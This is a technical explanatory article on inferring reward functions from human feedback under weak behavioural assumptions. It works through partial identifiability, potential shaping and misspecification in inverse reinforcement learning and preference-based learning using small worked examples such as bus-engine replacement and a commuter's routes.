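# Inferring reward functions from human feedback under weak behavioural assumptions

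## Rewards, human feedback and what it means to identify a reward

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, action or response, with higher numbers meaning better. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, depends on a reward function because the system shifts towards whatever collects more reward. The function is easy to write down for chess, where a win is 1, a draw is 0 and a loss is −1. It is far from clear what to write for a robot that has to scramble an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work. Researchers therefore estimate the reward function from records of what people do or from people's answers about which of two outcomes is better.

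Neither source shows directly what somebody wants, because people slip, misjudge and get bored. Inferring reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function relates to what that person does or answers. The usual models are exact formulas that assume more than the evidence supports. Work on weak behavioural assumptions replaces the formula with a more believable claim, for instance that the person falls short of optimal by at most a stated amount, or picks the better of two options at least half the time. The question is then what one can still infer about the reward.

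### A decision problem with two states

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a problem small enough to solve by hand, a simplified version of the economist John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. Each period, a maintenance manager looks at an engine, which is in one of two states (low or high mileage), and chooses one of two actions (keep or replace).

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
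|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | Keep | 1 | Low or high, with equal chances |
| Low mileage | Replace | −0.5 | Low |
| High mileage | Keep | 0.2 | High |
| High mileage | Replace | −0.5 | Low |

This is a Markov decision process because the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the total reward over a sequence of states and actions, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor, here 0.9, for every period of delay. Suppose the manager keeps a low-mileage engine, replaces it in the next period because its mileage has become high, and then keeps the new one. The return over those three periods is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.36.

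What the manager should do today depends on where today's action leads. Write V(s) for the highest expected return available from state s, and Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Bellman's equation ties the two together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) in state s.

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states. With a low-mileage engine, keeping is worth 5.3448 and replacing 4.3103. With a high-mileage engine, keeping is worth 4.0793 and replacing 4.3103. V is the larger value in each state, so the best policy keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one, even though replacing a high-mileage engine gives a lower immediate reward than keeping it (−0.5 against 0.2).

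### Watching people and asking them

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation. The analyst has demonstrations, which are records of what a person (the demonstrator) did in each state, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Ng and Russell introduced the idea in 2000. As far as Rawat and Rust know, its largest published application is to Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

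*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several drawbacks of demonstrations. Somebody has to be able to perform the task well, a system that learns from a demonstrator struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and people often don't act the way they would want a machine to act. For example, someone who drives fast may want to be driven cautiously. Comparisons avoid some of these problems, because a rater only has to say which of two outcomes is better, which takes far less skill than producing a good one. Two groups independently proposed learning from such judgements in 2011, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later and now usually covers a wider range of feedback.

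The best-known use of reward learning from human feedback is training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements of model responses. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa but adds that political positions change, so the user should check. The rater prefers the second answer. Developers use many such records to fit a reward function over responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

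### The standard behavioural models

In the oldest model for demonstrations, the person always chooses optimally, taking an action with the highest Q(s, a) in each state s. Because the model assumes that people make no mistakes, a manager keeping a high-mileage engine even once would rule out the rewards in the table above.

Boltzmann-rational choice allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. The probability of action a in state s is

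π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β says how sharply choice responds to value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person approaches optimal choice. In the engine problem with β = 1, the manager keeps a low-mileage engine 73.8 per cent of the time and replaces a high-mileage one only 55.75 per cent of the time, because the values in that state are so close. With β = 10 the second figure is 91 per cent.

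Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s, under the name multinomial logit, but they justify it differently. In Daniel McFadden's version, the chooser makes no mistakes. Choices depend partly on passing tastes that the observer can't see, and if those tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look random to the observer and follow the formula. Rawat sets out the equivalence. Defending the formula takes different evidence depending on whether the randomness is attributed to people's mistakes or to what the observer can't see.

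Maximum causal entropy is a close relative. Here the demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The weight on the bonus is a temperature τ, and the resulting policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / τ), with V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, b) / τ).

This has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, with τ in place of 1/β. But V is now a soft average over later choices, where Bellman's equation took the best one, so the Q values change too. In the engine problem with τ = 1, the manager replaces high-mileage engines 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 55.75 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational manager with the same rewards. The rate is lower because the manager now plans for the randomness of later choices, which cuts the advantage of having a fresh engine from 1.03 to 0.73.

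For comparisons the standard is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. The probability that a rater prefers outcome A to outcome B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B). The logistic function σ is the link function, which turns this difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent and a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent. When the two outcomes are whole sequences of events, their returns replace r(A) and r(B). To fit the model, developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable, which means maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. People's judgements need not follow a logistic curve, and a later section discusses what happens when the curve's shape is unknown.

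### Two reasons for not knowing the reward

An estimated reward can be uncertain because there are too few data. For example, two short histories of a high-mileage engine have nearly equal returns. Replace then keep has return −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.40, and keep then keep has return 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the first history 50.5 per cent of the time. An analyst would need about 40,000 comparisons before that preference rate was two standard errors above 50 per cent. This uncertainty is estimation error, which enough data would remove.

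Adding 10 to every reward in the table raises both returns by 19, so the difference is still 0.02 and raters still split 50.5 to 49.5. No number of comparisons between histories of equal length can tell the two reward functions apart, so these data do not identify the reward function. In the usual definition, which Rawat repeats, the data identify a quantity if no two values of it would generate the same distribution of observations under the assumed model. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recounts how Tjalling Koopmans in 1949 formally separated identification problems from those caused by limited data. Koopmans imagined an investigator who already knows the exact probability distribution behind the data, and asked what that investigator still could not determine. More data of the same kind would not help such an investigator, but data of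 a different kind might.

The shift by a constant is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies, but other gaps matter. Suppose an outsider knows everything about the engine except the replacement cost c, and watches an optimal manager who keeps every low-mileage engine and replaces every high-mileage one. Keeping a high-mileage engine forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Following the manager's policy from the same state is worth (0.9 − 0.55c) / 0.145. The second value must be at least as large as the first, so c is at most 0.61 / 0.55, or about 1.11. The low-mileage decisions imply only that c is at least −1, so the outsider can't even rule out that replacement is a benefit rather than a cost. Watching the manager for longer would not narrow the interval from −1 to 1.11.

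That interval is an example of a feasible set, which contains all the reward functions compatible with the data and the behavioural model. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds its framework on this idea. Each piece of feedback is a constraint, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint. A reward is partially identified when unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. The next section covers how much ambiguity each standard model leaves, even when the model is exactly right.

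### Where partial identification comes from

Econometricians call the same object the identified set. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) begins its history of the idea with Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 wanted to estimate the slope of a line relating two variables that were both measured with error. He showed that regressing the first variable on the second gives one limit for the true slope, that the reverse regression gives the other, and that the correlations are equally consistent with every value in between. In 1944 Marschak and Andrews bounded the parameters of a production function partly by assuming that the best firm was at most five times as good as the worst. An assumed limit on how far a demonstrator falls short of the best policy plays much the same role.

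These papers had little influence for decades. Marc Nerlove, reviewing the 1944 work in 1965, thought it a "fundamental defect" that the method gave a range instead of a unique estimate. Charles Manski revived the approach in the late 1980s, and his standard example is missing data. Suppose 80 per cent of a sample answers a survey question and 60 per cent of those say yes. The share of the whole population that would say yes is then between 48 per cent, if none of the nonrespondents would, and 68 per cent, if all of them would. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this range. An analyst who assumes that nonresponse is unrelated to opinion gets exactly 60 per cent, while one who assumes only that nonrespondents are no more likely than respondents to say yes gets a range of 48 to 60 per cent.

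In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) named the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that conclusions become less believable as an analyst assumes more. The law doesn't include a way to measure credibility, and Manski concedes that the concept may not have a deep definition. He recommends starting with what the data and the safest assumptions imply, then adding assumptions one at a time to see what each adds to the conclusions.

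One objection is that the ranges are too wide to be useful, and sometimes they are. Tamer answers that researchers can learn a good deal by combining data with some theory, even where they would learn little from data alone. He takes more seriously the worry that, because all empirical work rests on assumptions, nobody can say where to stop relaxing them. He advises relaxing the assumptions that researchers dispute most and can test least. For human feedback, the exact formula for human error seems to me an obvious candidate.

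### What a weak assumption buys

A behavioural assumption is weak when it permits many patterns of behaviour, so it usually yields a set of rewards where a strong assumption might yield a single value. The table below adapts a list by Lazzati and Metelli and adds the majority assumption for comparisons.

| Behavioural model | Behaviour it permits | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only the best policies | Those under which the recorded policy earns the maximum expected return |
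| Maximum causal entropy, τ known | One policy for each reward function | Those for which the recorded policy maximises return plus the entropy bonus |
| Suboptimality bound t | Any policy within t of the best | Those under which the recorded policy earns at least the maximum minus t |
| Bradley-Terry, preference probability q | One probability for each difference in return | Those with a difference of exactly log(q / (1 − q)) |
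| Better option chosen at least half the time | Any probability from one half upwards | Those that rank the majority's choice at least as high |

Strong assumptions can also leave a set of possible rewards. Optimal choice is about as strict as a model of behaviour gets, and it still left the replacement cost anywhere between −1 and 1.11. If we rule out negative costs, which seems safe for engines, the range is 0 to 1.11. Allowing the manager to give up as much as 1 unit of expected return, starting from a low-mileage engine, widens the range to between 0 and 1.43.

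Sharper models can each infer a single cost from the same record and still disagree about what it is. Suppose the manager instead replaces 55.75 per cent of high-mileage engines, and the outsider knows that frequency exactly and again lacks only the cost. An optimal manager would mix like this only when indifferent, which implies a cost of 1.11. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives 0.50, and maximum causal entropy with τ = 1 gives about 0.13. The manager's low-mileage decisions would help to choose between the models, but less so if β and τ were also unknown, as they normally are.

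If we assume only that the manager takes the better action at least half the time, the cost lies between 0 and 1.11, a range that contains all three answers. Weak assumptions like this are easier to believe than strong ones, but they still need justification because they can be wrong. The maximum-causal-entropy manager from earlier, whose true cost was 0.5, replaced high-mileage engines only 48.8 per cent of the time, although replacing them was the better action. Under the majority assumption, we would wrongly infer that not replacing them was better.

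Lazzati and Metelli observe that the popular algorithms for learning from demonstrations and comparisons pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how large an error this could cause.

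## What remains ambiguous when the model of the human is exactly right

If an analyst has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person chooses, there is no estimation error and no misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how people really behave). Any remaining ambiguity comes from the kind of feedback used, and weakening the behavioural model can only add to it.

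### The inequalities for an optimal demonstrator

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the state, so the reward function R is a list with one number per state. We relabel the actions in each state so that the demonstrator always chooses action 1, and write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1 and Pₐ for the matrix under another action a.

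The demonstrator's expected returns satisfy V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so action 1 is optimal exactly when it leads to next states that are worth at least as much on average. That means P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

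This is one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action, so a computer can check a candidate reward quickly. But R = 0 always satisfies them, because every policy then earns zero and is therefore optimal. Any constant reward satisfies them too, because the probabilities in each row of P₁ and Pₐ sum to 1 and the constant cancels. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone who wants nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like someone with real preferences. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise the indifferent person would therefore have to misread the person with preferences.

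In the engine problem from the previous section, only constant reward functions satisfy the inequalities. The manager keeps low-mileage engines, which risks high mileage, so a high-mileage engine must be worth at least as much as a low-mileage one. The manager also replaces high-mileage engines, so the reverse must hold. The two values are therefore equal, and so are the two rewards. The problem is that a reward that depends only on mileage cannot include a replacement cost.

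When rewards can depend on the action, the condition applies to the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than following the policy. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the advantage must be zero for actions the demonstrator takes and at most zero for all others. This condition admits rewards that do explain the manager's behaviour, along with a great many others.

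Ng and Russell picked the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the next-best action by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) still builds on this idea. This approach makes the problem easy to solve, but Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rightly describe the margin and the penalty as choices made to get a unique solution. An optimal demonstrator behaves the same way whether the alternative is slightly worse or disastrous, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer a wide margin.

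### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function never affect optimal behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell described the main family in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of zero for any state where the process ends. Then define a new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

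To see how potential shaping works, take a commuter who can be at the office, a café or home. The commuter can go from the office to the café or home, and from the café to the office or home. The day ends at home. Let γ be 0.9 and set the potentials to 2 for the office, 10 for the café and 0 for home.

| Journey | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Office to home | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
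| Office to café | 0 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Café to home | 6 | 6 + 0 − 10 = −4 |
| Café to office | 0 | 0 + 1.8 − 10 = −8.2 |

With the original rewards, going straight home from the office has return 5 and going via the café has return 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the café route is better. With the shaped rewards, the returns are 3 and 7 − 0.9 × 4 = 3.4. Both have fallen by 2, the potential of the office, so the café route is still better by 0.4. From the café, going home originally has return 6 and going back to the office has return 4.86. Shaping lowers both by 10, the potential of the café, to −4 and −5.14, so going home is still better.

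The potentials cancel along the way. The commuter gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 on reaching the café and loses 10 on leaving it one step later, which is also worth 9 after discounting. The same cancellation happens at every intermediate stop, so any complete route from state s₀ has return G′ = G − Φ(s₀). Since the commuter can't choose where to start, subtracting Φ(s₀) doesn't affect any choice.

The two columns describe very different people, though. One commuter gets nothing from reaching the café and likes arriving home after a coffee, while the other loves reaching the café and dislikes going home from it. Their routes would never distinguish them, so even the sign of an individual reward can be undetermined.

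A plain bonus is not shaping, because no matching amount is subtracted when the commuter leaves the café. Adding 2 to the original reward for reaching the café makes it best to shuttle between office and café forever, for a return of 10.5, compared with 7.4 for going home via the café. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. In a problem that never ends, shaping includes adding a constant to every reward. For instance, a potential of −100 in every state of the engine problem adds 10.

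### Moving reward between next states

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies another source of ambiguity, which appears when rewards can depend on what happens next. So far, keeping a low-mileage engine has earned 1 whether the mileage stayed low or became high. Suppose it instead earns 3 if the mileage stays low and −1 if it becomes high. With both outcomes equally likely, the average reward is still 1, so every Q-value is unchanged, and so is every policy calculated from Q-values.

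Next-state redistribution is any change to R(s, a, s′) that preserves its expected value over s′ for each state and action. Transitions that can't happen don't affect this expected value, so their rewards can be anything. Reward functions that differ only in this way can't be told apart, even from the human's exact Q-values.

The ambiguity disappears if the analyst assumes, as many papers do, that rewards depend only on the state and action. Whether that is reasonable depends on the person. A manager may well care whether the engine held up, and in that case the assumption is a claim about the manager's preferences that the analyst can't test from the recorded behaviour.

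### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data unchanged. In the table, a trajectory is a complete sequence of events from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite stretch of a trajectory. A transition is unreachable if no trajectory includes it.

| Source, with unlimited data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
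| Optimal policy | Every reward with the same optimal actions in every state, including those produced by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
| Boltzmann-rational policy, β known | Shaping and redistribution |
| Maximum-causal-entropy policy, τ known | Shaping and redistribution |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, β known | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
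| Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments, β known | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least shaping with the same potential in every starting state, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions; the full extent is unknown |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in the same order and zero at zero |

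The table's entry for an optimal policy assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so the analyst can treat an action that never appears as strictly worse. Without this assumption, which Skalse and colleagues concede may be demanding, the analyst cannot rule out the zero reward. The table also assumes that the analyst knows the policy in every state, but recorded behaviour covers only the states that people reach, which leaves the reward more ambiguous.

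A Boltzmann-rational manager's choices reveal more about the reward than an optimal manager's, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much worse it is than the best action. With β = 1, the manager replaces 55.75 per cent of high-mileage engines, and log(0.5575 / 0.4425) = 0.231 is exactly the gap between the Q-values of replacing and keeping. An optimal manager's decision to replace would show only that the gap is not negative. Shaping changes all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the gaps stay the same and shaping cannot be detected from the frequencies.

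For maximum causal entropy the ambiguity follows from the formulas in the previous section. If rewards depend on the state and action, rearranging those formulas gives

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The analyst knows π but not V, and any choice of V gives a reward that reproduces the policy, so one number per state remains free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised this set of rewards and illustrated it with a randomly generated problem of 10 states and 5 actions. There are 50 rewards to find, but the policy has only 4 independent probabilities per state, or 40 in total. Given the exact policy and transition probabilities, their fitting procedure found a reward that closely reproduced the behaviour, but the true reward was still undetermined.

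Setting V to zero everywhere gives an odd reward function in the set, in which the reward for an action is τ times the log of how often the person takes it. Under this reward function, the manager with τ = 1 who replaced 48.8 per cent of high-mileage engines would get −0.72 for replacing and −0.67 for keeping, and would see no benefit in having a fresh engine tomorrow. The previous section found a single replacement cost of 0.13 because it assumed that the outsider already knew all the other rewards.

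Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories reveal only differences in return. If raters compare every other trajectory with one reference trajectory, their answers give each return relative to the reference, but not the return of the reference itself. The data therefore determine the returns only up to an additive constant. Skalse and colleagues show that adding a constant to every return is equivalent to potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential.

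With an explicit rationality parameter β, the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another equal β times the difference in their returns. If 73 per cent of raters prefer one trajectory, the log-odds are about 1, so the difference could be 1 with β = 1 or 10 with β = 0.1. When β is unknown, preferences determine the return only up to an additive constant and a positive scale. For language models, raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. These constants don't affect the choice between responses to one prompt, but they make scores on different prompts incomparable.

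Comparisons of fragments can resolve even the constant, because fragments can differ in length. If a rater compared a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, the log-odds would be β times the reward for that step. It is unclear how a person would interpret this comparison, which amounts to asking whether the step is better than nothing happening. The result is best read as a limit on what comparisons could reveal if people could answer any of them.

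We learn less from noiseless comparisons than from noisy ones. A rater who never errs reveals only the order of the returns. If a Bradley-Terry rater prefers one history 50.5 per cent of the time, we can also infer that the returns differ by 0.02. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. I think this is the most important qualification in their results, because much of the apparent information comes from the formula. If we know only that raters pick the better option more often than not, a 50.5 per cent preference establishes the order of the returns but not the size of the difference.

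A ranking of trajectories is sometimes enough to fix the ratio between two rewards. If one step of action B exactly ties with two successive steps of action A, and γ is 0.9, then B's reward must be 1.9 times A's. But a ranking can also be too little to determine the best choice under uncertainty. Suppose one set of three trajectories has returns 0, 1 and 10, and another has returns 0, 9 and 10. A noiseless rater would rank both sets the same way. An even chance of the best or worst trajectory has an expected return of 5, which is better than taking the middle trajectory for certain in the first set but worse in the second. If raters could also compare gambles, their answers would settle this and leave only the constant, the scale and the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined.

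### When the ambiguity is harmless

An analyst doesn't need the exact reward function if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues formalise this condition. Let f be the process that turns a reward function into data, and let g be the calculation the analyst wants to perform with the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for g if any two rewards with f(R₁) = f(R₂) also have g(R₁) = g(R₂).

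If g is finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from, every source in the table passes except noiseless comparisons, which can fail when outcomes are uncertain. So the two commuters from earlier pose no problem for a machine that has to plan the same commute.

When the demonstrator is optimal, this adds little, because the machine could have copied the demonstrator without inferring a reward. It is more useful when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. Under every reward compatible with the behaviour of the manager who replaces 55.75 per cent of high-mileage engines, the best policy is to replace all of them, so the machine can do better than the manager.

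The test also assumes that training will find the best policy, which it often doesn't. The behaviour of an optimal commuter who always goes home via the café is compatible with a reward of −100 for going straight home. If training missed the café route home, shuttling between the office and the café forever would score higher under this reward than going straight home. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the ranking of all policies may be prudent, but leave open how much ambiguity that would allow.

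A change of environment is a bigger problem. Suppose the engines move to a rougher route, where a low-mileage engine that is kept reaches high mileage 90 per cent of the time. With the original reward of 1 for keeping a low-mileage engine, the best policy is still to keep low-mileage engines and replace high-mileage ones, and the expected return from a fresh engine is 3.29. With the redistributed reward of 3 or −1, the average reward for keeping a low-mileage engine is now 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, and the best policy is never to replace anything. Under the original reward, that policy returns 2.88, about an eighth less. The analyst could not have distinguished the two rewards using any record of behaviour on the old route, because they were equivalent there.

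The loss could be larger. If keeping earns x when the mileage stays low and 2 − x when it becomes high, the average on the old route is always 1, but on the new route it is 1.8 − 0.8x, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities for a state and action change, redistribution can give that action any expected reward in the new environment. The result covers every data source that one could calculate from Q-values, including all the policies in the table.

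Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies on rewards that depend on the next state, but ruling out such rewards doesn't solve the problem. If a high-mileage engine has a potential of 5 and the shaping term is averaged over next states on the old route, the rewards become 3.25 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing a low-mileage engine, and −0.3 for keeping and −5.5 for replacing a high-mileage one. These rewards depend only on state and action, and on the old route they imply exactly the same behaviour as the originals. On the rough route, the best policy under them is again never to replace the engine. Shaping preserves optimal behaviour in any environment when its terms depend on the actual next state, but these averages incorporate the old route's probabilities. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity,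 as a later section discusses.

### Demonstrators who discount differently

Exponential discounting applies the same γ to every period of delay, which is why the potentials cancel in shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting fits people's behaviour better. A standard form weights a reward t periods away by 1 / (1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

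Suppose that k is 1 per day, so rewards today, tomorrow and the day after have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On Tuesday somebody chooses between a reward that day and a larger one on Wednesday. If the rewards are 3 and 4, they are worth 3 and 2 on Tuesday. If they are 10 and 18, they are worth 10 and 9. The gap is 1 in both cases, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the early reward 73 per cent of the time, and observing more Tuesday choices would not show which pair of rewards is correct.

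But the best plan as judged on Monday is different. Rewards of 3 and 4 are then worth 1.5 and 1.33, so the person should take the early one, whereas rewards of 10 and 18 are worth 5 and 6, so the person should wait. This difference couldn't arise with exponential discounting, because an extra day's delay would reduce the value of both options by the same factor and so preserve their order.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This ambiguity is harmful even in the environment where the analyst collected the data.

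## How a slightly wrong model of the human distorts the inferred reward

The previous section assumed that the analyst knows exactly how the person chooses. In practice nobody does, and the standard formulas leave out most of what psychologists know about human decisions. Analysts hope that a nearly correct model of the person is enough to infer a nearly correct reward. Researchers have proved theorems for and against this, and much of the disagreement arises from differences in how many reward functions the analyst considers.

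### Data from one model, inference with another

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two behavioural models to describe the problem, where a behavioural model turns a reward function into a policy. The person has a true reward R* and behaves according to a model g, so with unlimited data the analyst sees the policy g(R*). The analyst wrongly assumes a model f and looks for a reward R′ that satisfies f(R′) = g(R*). f is robust to this mistake if every such R′ is close enough to R*.

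"Close enough" can mean that R′ and R* have the same optimal policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives Skalse and Abate's results for both standards.

| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies correct | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong rationality parameter β |
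| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong temperature τ, and some others with no simple description | A wrong temperature τ |

An analyst who assumes the human chooses optimally treats the recorded actions as optimal, so any departure from optimal choice changes which actions the analyst believes are best.

The Boltzmann-rational model is more forgiving because the analyst can misjudge the size of a mistake and still identify the best action. For example, an engine manager might choose the better action 60 per cent of the time, regardless of how much worse the other action is. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 infers that the wrong action is worse by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 for both low-mileage and high-mileage engines. In fact, replacing a low-mileage engine is worse than keeping it by 1.03, and keeping a high-mileage engine is worse than replacing it by 0.23. The analyst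 still correctly infers that the best policy is to keep low-mileage engines and replace high-mileage ones.

The inferred reward misranks policies other than the best one. When the engine starts with high mileage, always replacing it scores 0.41 higher than never replacing it under the inferred reward, but 7 lower under the true one. This matters if training fails to find the best policy and produces another. A wrong β does not change the ranking, because it multiplies every cost by the same factor.

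Even the weaker guarantee fails if the person's most common action isn't the best one, as with the maximum-causal-entropy manager from the first section. An analyst who assumed the manager was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly conclude that keeping high-mileage engines was better. Confusing two of the standard models is therefore enough to get the best action wrong.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

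These results classify two rewards only as equivalent or not, which treats a trivial error the same as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart the rewards are. The ordinary distance between two lists of reward values would be misleading, because doubling every reward produces a distant list but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but can give opposite rankings.

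Their measure, a STARC metric, takes three steps:

1. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, choose the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take the ordinary distance between the two results and halve it.

Suppose somebody chooses tea, coffee or water each morning, with rewards of 10, 9 and 0. In this example, the first step of the distance calculation only subtracts the average reward. If an analyst infers rewards of 9, 10 and 0, the distance from the truth is 0.09. If the analyst infers 10, 0 and 9, the distance is 0.82, even though tea is still the best choice, because the inferred rewards change the ranking of many policies that mix the drinks.

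A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank policies identically, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in reverse order. A reward function that is indifferent between all policies is at distance 0.5 from any that is not. The metric bounds worst-case regret from above and below, up to constants that depend on the environment, with regret measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

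Skalse and Abate prove that, by this measure, no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1 when the person's policy departs slightly from the assumed one. Both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models are continuous, meaning small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. If tea is worth 10.01 and coffee 10, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If a quirk lowers this to 49.75 per cent, the analyst infers that coffee is worth more than tea, and the distance is 1.

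However, getting the wrong drink lowers this person's reward by only 0.01. The metric doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it rescales every reward function to the same length. So the theorem is a good reason not to trust inferred rankings when people are nearly indifferent, but it doesn't show that small departures from the model usually lead to large losses of reward.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong transitions

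The results on discounting are more worrying. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that an analyst whose discount factor is even slightly wrong cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. In their 2023 paper, they had shown that an analyst with the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee the right optimal policies, but they had expected a nearly correct factor to give nearly correct results.

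The cause is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor used to calculate the shaping. Suppose, for example, that the commuter from the previous section is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and discounts by 0.9, while the analyst assumes 0.89. Both inferred rewards below reproduce the commuter's choices exactly under the analyst's assumption. The second adds shaping with a potential of 100 at the café.

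| Journey | True reward | First inferred reward | Second inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to home | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Office to café | 0 | 0.06 | 89.06 |
| Café to home | 6 | 6 | −94 |
| Café to office | 0 | 0.05 | −99.95 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, going home via the café has a return of 5.40 under either inferred reward, compared with 5 for going straight home. With the true factor of 0.9, the café route has a return of 5.46 under the first reward but only 4.46 under the second, so optimising the second reward would wrongly send this commuter straight home.

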